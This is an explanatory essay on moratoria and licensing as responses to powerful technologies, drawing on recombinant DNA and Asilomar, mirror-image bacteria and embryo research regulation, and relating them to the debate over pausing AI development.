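# Moratoria and licensing as responses to powerful new technologies: historical cases and the debate over pausing AI

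## What a moratorium, a licence and a permissive rule each do

A moratorium temporarily halts an activity, such as a type of experiment or the construction of a type of plant. A licensing regime forbids an activity unless an authority has approved the operator, the site, the product or the individual use. A permissive regime lets anyone carry on the activity within general law, and leaves courts and regulators to deal with harm after it happens. Since the 1970s, governments, research funders and scientists have applied one or another of these approaches to recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), human embryo research, stem cells, mitochondrial donation (a form of IVF that uses part of a donor's egg to spare a child an inherited disease), heritable genome editing, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and nuclear power. People now disagree about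 which approach to apply to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want a pause, some want government approval of new models, and some want developers left largely free.

The three responses differ most clearly in what happens when nobody makes a decision. Under a moratorium, the work remains stopped. Under a licensing regime, applicants cannot start until they get an answer, while existing licence holders carry on. Under a permissive rule, the work continues.

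The default also determines who has to produce the evidence. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a policy paper on acting under uncertain risk, says that prior approval reverses the burden of proof, because the law treats a product as dangerous until the business that wants to sell it has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Without an approval procedure, users or public authorities may have to prove the danger. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary of the paper, this is the usual position in Europe, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

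### Scope, author and exit

Moratoria can vary widely in scope. They can halt research, public funding for research, use or sale. The limits the United States set on stem-cell research in 2001 applied only to federal funding, so privately funded laboratories could continue. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed embryo research and fertility treatment since 1991, has authority over both private and public clinics.

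Scientists can also call a halt without a government. In 1974 they paused certain recombinant DNA experiments, though no statute required it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why research is easier to stop this way than a product on the market. Public funders choose which projects to pay for and on what terms, privately funded laboratories tend to follow their lead, and the researchers in a field form a small network whose members can debate a pause among themselves. By contrast, a technology already in wide use has owners, workers and customers who want to keep it.

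A halt can end on a set date, on a finding or by a fresh decision, and this choice matters as much as what the halt covers. A set date favours those who want to resume, because the halt lapses unless somebody renews it. For example, the clause in the American federal budget that blocks mitochondrial donation expires with each budget unless Congress puts it back. If the halt ends only on a finding, it lasts as long as the question stays open, which favours those who want it to continue. The European Commission prefers this approach, calling precautionary measures provisional and tying their end to advances in knowledge rather than to a date.

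Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country that restricts a product on insufficient evidence must seek the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission adds that tight budgets and political priorities do not excuse long delays in the research. This duty matters even more when the moratorium is on research, because if it halts the experiments that would settle the question, the finding that should end it may never come.

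A permanent ban has no exit condition, and a moratorium whose exit condition nobody could meet is in practice a ban. Maas (2022) surveys technologies that states and inventors delayed or gave up in *Paths Untaken*, and distinguishes delay from restraint, his term for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a risk, but considers it disproportionate in other cases.

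A moratorium can exist without being formally enacted. No European law suspended the approval of genetically modified products, yet no such product got through the approval procedure between 1998 and 2003, according to the American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. In June 1999 five member states (Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg) issued a declaration on suspending new authorisations. The European side denied before a World Trade Organization panel that there was a moratorium, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative. The panel found that a general de facto moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003, and ruled against the European side for undue delay.

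The denial shows that this kind of halt is awkward because nobody has to defend it and nobody has stated what would end it. It can even be unintentional. Maas reports that English investors did not invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Its most cited wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under that wording, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

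This claim is narrower than its supporters and critics often suppose, because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open what to do. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) found no universally accepted definition of the precautionary principle. It reported that most experts do not think the principle calls for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof, but that they disagree about how to decide when to act.

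Under the Commission's version of the precautionary principle, officials must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as fully as they can. They can invoke the principle only if the risk remains uncertain. Their response must be proportionate, consistent with the treatment of similar risks, and open to revision. They must also weigh the disadvantages of acting against those of not acting, in the short and the long term, though the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations. Precautionary measures can include funding a research programme or issuing a public warning, and the Commission also counts a decision to do nothing as a legitimate response.

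Read this way, the principle is compatible with a moratorium, a licence or a permissive rule backed by research. It gives a reason to consider restriction early, but it cannot show that a particular restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the cases that matter most, the size of both is disputed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early has its own difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, regulators began to clean up car exhausts when millions of dirty cars were already on the road.

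Collingridge thought that technology could still be controlled. The remedies Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which a society comes to depend on one technology. He favoured systems of many small units over a few very large ones, because a mistake in a small unit is easier to correct. These remedies share the principle that decisions should be easy to reverse when foresight is poor. A moratorium with a working exit condition meets that standard, but a permissive rule does so only while the technology can still be withdrawn.

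Later experience has made the dilemma less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology often does harm by old mechanisms. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits pollutants whose behaviour regulators understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the risks were hard to calculate, but competent organisations ran the facilities and engineers could build in many layers of protection. In risky research, knowledge was weakest but control was strongest, which is why halts were possible. The article acknowledges that these research cases prove little. Nothing terrible happened after recombinant DNA work resumed, but the scientists may have assessed the risk well, or the assessment may have been a ritual and they were lucky.

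Its list of hard cases includes technologies that are difficult to define precisely, such as AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A rule based on such a broad label tends to restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and a small technical change can put a project outside the definition. A licensing authority at least examines each application individually, but someone still has to decide who must apply.

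### A small decision model

A short calculation shows when each response pays. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and no published study stands behind it.

Suppose a technology is hazardous with probability p. If it is hazardous it causes a loss L, and otherwise it yields a benefit V. Going ahead at once is then worth (1−p)V − pL on average, and the model assumes that this is positive. With V = 100, L = 1000 and p = 0.05, the sum is 95 − 50 = 45. The technology is a good bet with a small chance of disaster. (If p were above about 0.09, going ahead would lose on average and an outright ban would do better.)

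Now suppose society waits. The delay costs B in every case. If there is a hazard, the wait reveals it with probability q, and society then drops the technology and avoids the loss. Waiting beats going ahead if

qpL > B.

With q = 0.5 and B = 10, waiting avoids an expected loss of 25 and so gains 15.

A licensing regime works through an examiner, who catches a share d of hazards and mistakenly refuses a share f of safe applications. The system costs c to run. Licensing beats permission if

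pdL > (1−p)fV + c.

With d = 0.6, f = 0.1 and c = 3, the examiner avoids an expected loss of 30. Subtracting 9.5 for wrongful refusals and 3 for administration leaves a gain of 17.5.

| Response | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Gain over going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, q = 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Waiting, q = 0.1 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Licensing, d = 0.6 | 30 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Licensing, d = 0.1 | 5 | 12.5 | −7.5 |

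The size of the possible disaster is the same in all four rows, but the rows differ in how much people learn by waiting and how well the examiner can identify dangerous applications. Waiting breaks even at q = 0.2 and licensing at d = 0.25. In the last row, where d = 0.1 and f = 0.1, the examiner refuses dangerous and safe applications at the same rate, which is no better than refusing them at random.

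The two responses also interact. If a pause comes before licensing and the two catch hazards independently, the pause avoids a further loss of 10 but costs 10, so it adds nothing. But suppose the pause reveals no hazard and instead gives the examiner time to improve from d = 0.1 to d = 0.6. The pause and licence together then gain 7.5, whereas licensing at d = 0.1 without a pause would lose 7.5.

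### What the numbers depend on

The effect of a moratorium depends on q, which varies with how people learn about the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where knowledge grows as time passes, from learning by doing, where it grows as people scale the technology up. If a hazard appears only at scale, people learn little during a complete halt, and q is close to zero. They learn more by scaling up, but in the paper's model they cannot scale back down.

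As a middle course between a halt and permission, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator cap how far the technology may grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives society the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how far the firm's interests diverge from everyone else's. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also finds that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Both results come from models, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's requires a regulator who can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap.

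A pause can also make the technology safer if people use the time to develop protections. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this to AI, using a scenario built on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To bring the most capable system under a chosen limit on the monthly chance of catastrophe, safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. This takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to the research. It would take about 34 months if the research were half as productive, and the scenario allows only 30 before a rival catches up. Nobody has measured how productive the research would be. Gan also notes that a pause removes only the danger of building stronger systems, and the danger from those already running remains.

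The biggest omission from the small model above is the rival. If a rival would cause the same loss anyway, the party that waits bears the delay and gets no protection. With the numbers used here, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance that a rival would do so passes 60 percent. Maas thinks people overrate this danger because they remember arms races and forget the weapons that states never built, but he concedes that several features that helped past restraint are absent or weaker in AI.

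Evasion is missing too. A developer may move to a country or a funding source that the rule does not cover, and the most reckless developers may never apply for a licence, which lowers d where it matters most. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, finds that effective controls tend to concentrate on physical assets, because knowledge and software are far harder to govern.

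Finally, the model assumes that the examiner is honest and well informed. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that the scientists and companies best placed to learn of a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Firms may also capture the authority, bending it to their own interests to get a dangerous product approved or to keep competitors out. A halt can be misused in the same way, and the European Commission wrote its guidelines partly to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext for protecting their own producers.

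## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary halt that became graded oversight, 1974 to the 1980s

The pause in recombinant DNA research was the first well-known case of scientists halting their own work. From July 1974 to February 1975, molecular biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments because eleven American colleagues had asked them to, then resumed under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these rules into detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978.

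Scientists first reported the recombinant DNA technique in 1972. To use it, they cut a gene out of one organism and join it to DNA that a bacterium will copy, often a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA). Each time the bacterium divides, both daughter cells inherit the gene, so a culture soon holds enough copies to study. If the bacterium can also read the gene, it makes the corresponding protein. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by the NIH official Talbot, lists insulin, growth hormone and interferon among the human and animal proteins that bacteria could produce by then.

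Scientists were worried about the usual host, *Escherichia coli*, because it lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. An altered strain might escape from a laboratory carrying antibiotic resistance, a toxin, or genes from a tumour virus.

Yi (2025) traces the alarm over recombinant DNA to an experiment planned in the Stanford laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg. The graduate student Janet Mertz proposed putting DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into bacteria. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and that autumn Berg postponed the experiment. Fredrickson (1991) gives a detailed account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, but he was the NIH director who issued the guidelines, so he had a stake in how people remembered them.

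Even then the evidence of danger was thin. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, but the available data on several million recipients did not suggest any change in cancer rates. Scientists reviewed the data at a January 1973 meeting and agreed that only a fuller study could settle the question.

### The halt of 1974

In June 1973, at a Gordon Research Conference, Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. With only half a day of the conference left, the participants debated for about half an hour and voted to approach the National Academy of Sciences. On their behalf, Singer and Söll (1973) asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem and recommend action.

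The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group for a single day in April 1974. The result was a letter that appeared that July. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two classes of experiment:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that those strains lacked, or that combined resistances to clinically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature;
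- linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For a wider group of experiments, those joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the letter's signers asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. Other work could continue. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the letter as requesting a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which makes the halt sound much broader than it was.

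The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They set no fixed end date for the deferral. It would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, but an international meeting early in 1975 would review progress.

According to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the halt. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but some direct evidence supports the claim. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, announced that he was stopping plasmid experiments already under way, and sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum to colleagues. Others resented the request. The journal *Nature* dropped a word when it printed the letter, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson read the misprinted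 version as a ban on research he had done for years.

### Asilomar

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose the guests, and about 150 people attended, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Almost all were molecular biologists, though a few lawyers came and a handful of the scientists worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

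On the second day, James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the halt. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Knowledge of the hazards had hardly changed. Fredrickson observes that the scientists could answer their remaining questions only by doing the kinds of experiment they were thinking of forbidding, which is the weakness of research halts described in the previous section.

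Scientists at the meeting found a way to meet the other half of the condition for ending the halt. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, which means using bacteria and carrier DNA so weakened that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. Scientists did not need to know how dangerous an organism was if they could be confident that it would die if it escaped. One group of researchers worked late that night and by morning had drafted a design for a safer carrier.

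On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, that courts might hold researchers liable for accidents, and that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. In Fredrickson's account, the scientists came away more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

On the last morning, an overwhelming majority backed Brenner's proposition that work should proceed with safeguards and that the pause was over. The full statement passed with four or five votes against, including those of Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

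The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles. Scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Standards were to be stricter at the start and to change as knowledge improved. Most of the work that the 1974 letter had put off could now go ahead with precautions. Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those using toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

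### Matching containment to risk

A new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The detailed guidelines took another 16 months. Fredrickson held a public meeting on the draft in February 1976 and released the final text on 23 June. It applied to NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors from that day (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

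The guidelines rated physical containment (the barriers around the work) from P1 to P4 and biological containment (the weakness of the organism) from EK1 to EK3. The "K" refers to K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used.

| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, including safety cabinets for some operations |
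| P3 | A whole laboratory with air flowing inwards |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety animal feeding tests had confirmed |

Some experiments remained forbidden, and each permitted type had a required level on both scales. A scientist planning a project looked up its category to find what kind of laboratory and strain it needed. A biosafety committee at the university oversaw the work, and the NIH and its advisers ruled on matters such as whether a weakened strain qualified as EK2.

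This was a form of licensing tied to funding rather than to the research itself. Breaking the rules was not a crime, but a laboratory that did so could lose its grant. The threat was serious because, according to the National Library of Medicine, the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects.

Grading also limited the strictest precautions to a small part of the field, but researchers still felt the burden. At Asilomar, one working group had put every experiment using random fragments of animal DNA in its highest hazard class, which dismayed scientists who would have had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories.

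### How the rules loosened

The most important evidence concerned K-12. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Some of this reasoning was already available at Asilomar in 1975. Anderson and a British colleague presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one working group had made similar calculations, but participants had too little time to absorb either.

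Further workshops examined viruses and plant diseases. Scientists using recombinant DNA techniques also discovered that the genes of animals and plants contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot edit out. An animal gene copied straight from the genome was therefore less likely to work in a bacterium than people had feared. A longer halt might have delayed this discovery.

In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. It also greatly relaxed the rules for work with E. coli K-12. Under a new procedure, anyone could propose an amendment, which the NIH would publish for comment and the advisory committee would debate in public. From then until 1982 officials amended the guidelines about every three months, mostly to lighten requirements and widen exemptions.

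The guidelines appear to have eventually exempted most recombinant DNA work, though the evidence here does not give an exact percentage. Talbot reports that most recombinant DNA experiments in the early 1980s used K-12, and later versions of the rules freed most K-12 work from the guidelines. The National Institutes of Health's *Appendix C. Exemptions*, from the 2002 edition, still exempts such experiments on certain conditions.

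The NIH issued its formal plan for assessing the risks in September 1979, nine months after the first major relaxation of the rules. That relaxation rested largely on expert judgment about K-12 and several years without an accident, rather than on experimental proof of safety. By 1983, according to Talbot, laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones and no actual hazard had come to light.

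### Cambridge, Congress and Britain

The dispute continued outside the profession after Asilomar. Talbot recounts that in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt their P3 and P4 work for six months while a review board studied it. The board's seven members, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA, included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business.

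The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council adopted its report the following month. The board's position was nearly the same as the scientists', but the council had the power, which the scientists lacked, to make the rules binding in the city. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland also gave the guidelines legal force.

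Congress tried to do the same nationally. The guidelines covered only institutions with federal funding, and a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend them to private industry. Maxine Singer agreed, writing in a letter that the rules should cover all American work regardless of who paid for it, and that a federal law would prevent a confusing mix of state and local rules.

In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills, and more than 100 witnesses appeared before four subcommittees. The sponsors disagreed over the provisions, and no bill reached the floor of either house. From 1980 the NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily with its guidelines. Companies had reason to take part, since NIH approval offered the public reassurance. By 1983, 51 had registered their biosafety committees, and some had sought approval before producing insulin and other proteins in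 large volumes.

In Britain, a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and in 1976 the government set up a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to examine proposed experiments. By 1991, according to Fredrickson, the group's successor was advising a statutory regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Britain thus had a regulator with legal authority over the work, which Congress had failed to create in the United States.

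### Did Asilomar work?

In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, described the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. Others have since cited the conference as a precedent for new fields, including AI.

The halt succeeded under unusually easy conditions. The technique was only two years old, and the 1974 letter refers to "several groups" planning to use it more widely. By 1983, thousands of laboratories were using it. The signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had carried out some of the leading experiments, so the people asking for restraint had the most to give up. Few companies had products at stake. The halt also covered only two classes of experiment, so scientists who complied still had plenty of other work.

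Scientists observed the halt requested in the 1974 letter to protect their reputations within a small profession, as no funding rule enforced it. Grant funding began to matter in February 1975, when the interim rules took effect. Funding conditions could not bind private firms, and the voluntary scheme that covered them began only in 1980.

The organisers also kept the subject narrow. The summary statement covers accidents and containment but contains no proposals on biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes, although someone could misuse even a perfectly contained organism. On the third day, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had a part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The French participant Philippe Kourilsky later regretted that nobody had invited ecologists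 with a global view.

The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that the scientists restrained themselves partly to avoid legislation. The effect of the lawyers' evening session supports this, though self-interest does not make the precautions worse. Mixed motives probably made the agreement possible, because researchers who cared little about the hazard still had a reason to accept the rules.

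It is much harder to credit Asilomar with preventing harm. Talbot concluded that scientists had at first overestimated the hazards. If so, the halt and the stricter guidelines prevented little or nothing, and the delay did more harm than good. Fredrickson replies that the conference shouldn't be judged by what came later, since its participants had to decide in ignorance. He is right that they should not be called unreasonable in hindsight. But Asilomar is evidence that pauses avert disasters only if a disaster would otherwise have happened, and nothing in this case shows that one would have.

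The halt caused only a modest delay. It lasted seven months, and bacteria were making the hormone somatostatin by 1977 and human insulin by 1979. The guidelines were probably a greater burden, because their strict early version lasted two and a half years, including 18 months after the Falmouth workshop. The NIH spent part of those 18 months consulting the public. It mailed its proposed revision to more than 2,500 people, allowed 60 days for comment and held a hearing.

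Accounts also differ on whether Asilomar calmed the public. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists with easing public concern. Fredrickson, who had to manage the aftermath, describes half a decade of recrimination, with court cases, angry town meetings and drafts of restrictive laws. Public representation on the advisory committees grew during that quarrel. The NIH committee began with 14 scientists and no lay members. By the end of 1978 it had 25 seats, at least six for people who knew fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Each local committee also had to include two outsiders to represent the surrounding community.

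### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror-image bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. They build their proteins, for example, from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these molecules. The scientists feared that immune systems, which recognise molecules by shape, would often fail to detect it, and that the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check would not attack it.

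Like the signatories of 1974, several members of the 2024 group were asking for limits on research they had hoped to do themselves. Weakened strains had made it possible to resume recombinant DNA work after Asilomar, but the 2024 group argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria even with built-in weaknesses, because a safeguard might fail and the damage could be irreversible. They asked funders to refuse support unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be exceptionally dangerous. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, and leaves open how they could meet it without building the organism.

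The call did not cover individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines, so scientists have to decide how far research may go from making molecules toward making a cell. They discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The 2024 group had estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. On that estimate, the call in 2026 still concerns an organism that nobody can make, and most laboratories give up very little by complying.

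## Embryo research and IVF: Britain licensed, Germany prohibited, the United States left it to the market

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. The treatment often leaves spare embryos. Scientists wanted to study them, but such research usually destroys the embryos.

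Evidence about bacteria eventually settled much of the argument over recombinant DNA, but no experiment can show whether it is wrong to destroy a human embryo. Britain set up a licensing authority, Germany made embryo research a crime, and the US federal government refused to pay for it but left private clinics and laboratories largely unregulated.

### The Warnock report

The British government appointed an inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984), usually called the Warnock committee, asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It declined to rule on when life or personhood begins, because its members thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgments. They concluded that an embryo deserved some legal protection, though less than a child or an adult, and that nobody should use one for research if animals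 or another method would do.

Opponents of research told the committee that an embryo's potential gives it the same right to life as a child, and that it cannot consent to an experiment. Some supporters considered an embryo only a collection of cells, but more thought that it was owed respect and that the benefits of research could outweigh this. The members noted that infertility treatment could not have advanced without embryo research, and thirteen of the sixteen supported allowing such research under licence.

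The members were more closely divided on whether scientists could create embryos purely for research. Four who accepted research on spare embryos objected to this, which left nine in favour and seven against. The objectors thought it inconsistent to give the embryo a special status and then create one with no chance of implanting in a womb. They also feared that using embryos in research would become routine. The majority replied that a spare embryo has no chance of implanting either. Spare embryos also tend to be weaker, because doctors transfer the best ones. Research on fertilisation itself will also sometimes create an embryo.

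The committee then needed a time limit, and its witnesses had proposed several.

| Proposed limit | Who favoured it, or why |
|---|---|
| About day 6, when implantation begins | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
| Days 11 to 13, when implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, because early neural development begins |
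| A few days before day 22 or 23 | An argument from pain: the neural tube, which becomes the spinal cord, has not begun to close |
| Shortly before the first nervous activity, at an unknown later date | Another version of the argument from pain |

The committee chose day 14 because a line of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo at about day 15. Occasionally two streaks form, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can arise, so the committee took the streak as the start of an individual's development. It settled on this landmark at a meeting on 9 November 1983, according to Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019). The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day figure to a 1979 US government report whose limit never became American law.

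The Warnock committee conceded that embryonic development is continuous and that there is no biological stage at which research must stop. It still wanted a precise limit, to calm public anxiety. It also proposed an independent licensing authority with its own inspectors, a chair from outside medicine and science, and many other lay members.

### Five years without a law

Parliament at first leaned towards prohibition. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have allowed doctors to create or keep an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. In February 1985 MPs backed the bill in principle by 238 votes to 66. But as a private member's bill it had little debating time, and its opponents used that time up, as the Labour MP Dennis Skinner did in June by moving the formal motion for a by-election.

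That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It inspected clinics and approved research projects that stayed within the 14-day limit. It had no legal power, so it relied on doctors and scientists to cooperate. They had good reason to, because most of the MPs who voted had just supported a ban.

The interval gave researchers time to produce evidence for MPs to consider. The Warnock committee had predicted that it would be a long time before doctors could detect abnormal embryos by removing a cell for testing. In April 1990 a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London, including Alan Handyside, Kate Hardy and Robert Winston, reported pregnancies from embryos tested this way. The team had tested the embryos for sex so that couples at risk of passing on certain inherited diseases that affect boys could have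 girls. Within days, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. Powell's bill would have stopped the work that made this test possible.

### How an HFEA licence works

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up the HFEA and prohibits anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The HFEA issues separate licences for treatment, storage and research, and for a few non-medical services such as supplying sperm.

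The HFEA cannot license anyone to keep an embryo after 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, or to place a human embryo in an animal. Amendments in 2008 also barred clinics from transferring an embryo whose nuclear DNA has been altered. Only Parliament can change these limits, either through a new Act or, where the existing Act allows, by approving regulations, as it did for mitochondrial donation in 2015.

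A research applicant has to pass several tests:

- The project must be necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the Act, such as treating infertility, understanding miscarriage or learning about serious disease.
- The HFEA must be satisfied that the project needs to use human embryos.
- The people whose eggs and sperm made the embryos must have consented in writing.
- A named person must take responsibility for the work, on premises that the licence specifies.

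Each research licence covers one project and lasts up to three years. HFEA inspectors check premises and records, and the authority can suspend or withdraw a licence. Anyone who works without a licence risks up to two years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years for anything that no licence could allow, such as keeping an embryo alive for 15 days.

The HFEA applied these tests to genome editing in 2016. Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, had asked the previous September for permission to edit genes in spare embryos that IVF patients had donated. The HFEA announced its approval in February. It allowed her to study the embryos for up to seven days but not to transfer them to a woman, and it required a research ethics committee to approve the work before she began. In 2017 her team reported that embryos without a working copy of a gene called *OCT4* failed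 to develop properly in their first week.

The Act controls access to the embryo, whatever a scientist wants to do with it. Genome editing therefore needed a licence even though nobody had foreseen the technique in 1990, and Parliament did not have to pass a new law. The embryo was a chokepoint, meaning something the work required and an authority could withhold.

### Germany: a criminal law with no licensing authority

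The German parliament passed its Embryo Protection Act in December 1990, about six weeks after the British Act became law. Memories of Nazi medicine and the constitutional protection of human dignity both weighed heavily in the debate. The Act makes it a crime to:

- fertilise an egg for any purpose other than a pregnancy in the woman it came from;
- use an embryo for any purpose that does not serve its preservation, which rules out destructive research;
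- transfer one woman's unfertilised egg to another woman, which rules out egg donation;
- transfer more than three embryos in one treatment cycle, or fertilise more eggs than the doctor means to transfer in that cycle;
- clone an embryo or alter the DNA of germline cells that people will use for reproduction.

Most of these offences carry a fine or up to three years in prison, and cloning and germline alteration carry up to five.

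In 1990 Germany's federal parliament could legislate on crime but had no general power over reproductive medicine. It therefore wrote a penal statute and created no authority that could grant exceptions or issue guidance, so a doctor with an unclear case had to risk prosecution. One Berlin doctor tested embryos for genetic disorders before transfer and then reported himself to the prosecutors. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his acquittal in 2010. The following year parliament allowed such testing in narrow circumstances, with an ethics commission's approval in each case. The British team had reported its first pregnancies after such testing some 21 years earlier.

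Scientists in Germany may not destroy embryos for research, but a 2002 law allows them to import embryonic stem cells if the cells came from embryos destroyed before a cut-off date. In 2008 parliament moved that date from the start of 2002 to May 2007. The cut-off was meant to keep German demand from causing more embryos to be destroyed abroad. Moving it weakened that rationale, because foreign laboratories could now hope that it would move again.

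Patients travelled too. Shenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Cross border reproductive care in six European countries*, surveyed people who had gone abroad for fertility treatment, and about four in five of those from Germany gave legal restrictions as a reason. The German ban on egg donation therefore mostly makes women who need donor eggs pay to travel. They can have the treatment in Spain or the Czech Republic, where German authorities have no control over its quality or over what records the clinic keeps for the child. In 2024 an expert commission appointed by the German government concluded that parliament could legalise egg donation.

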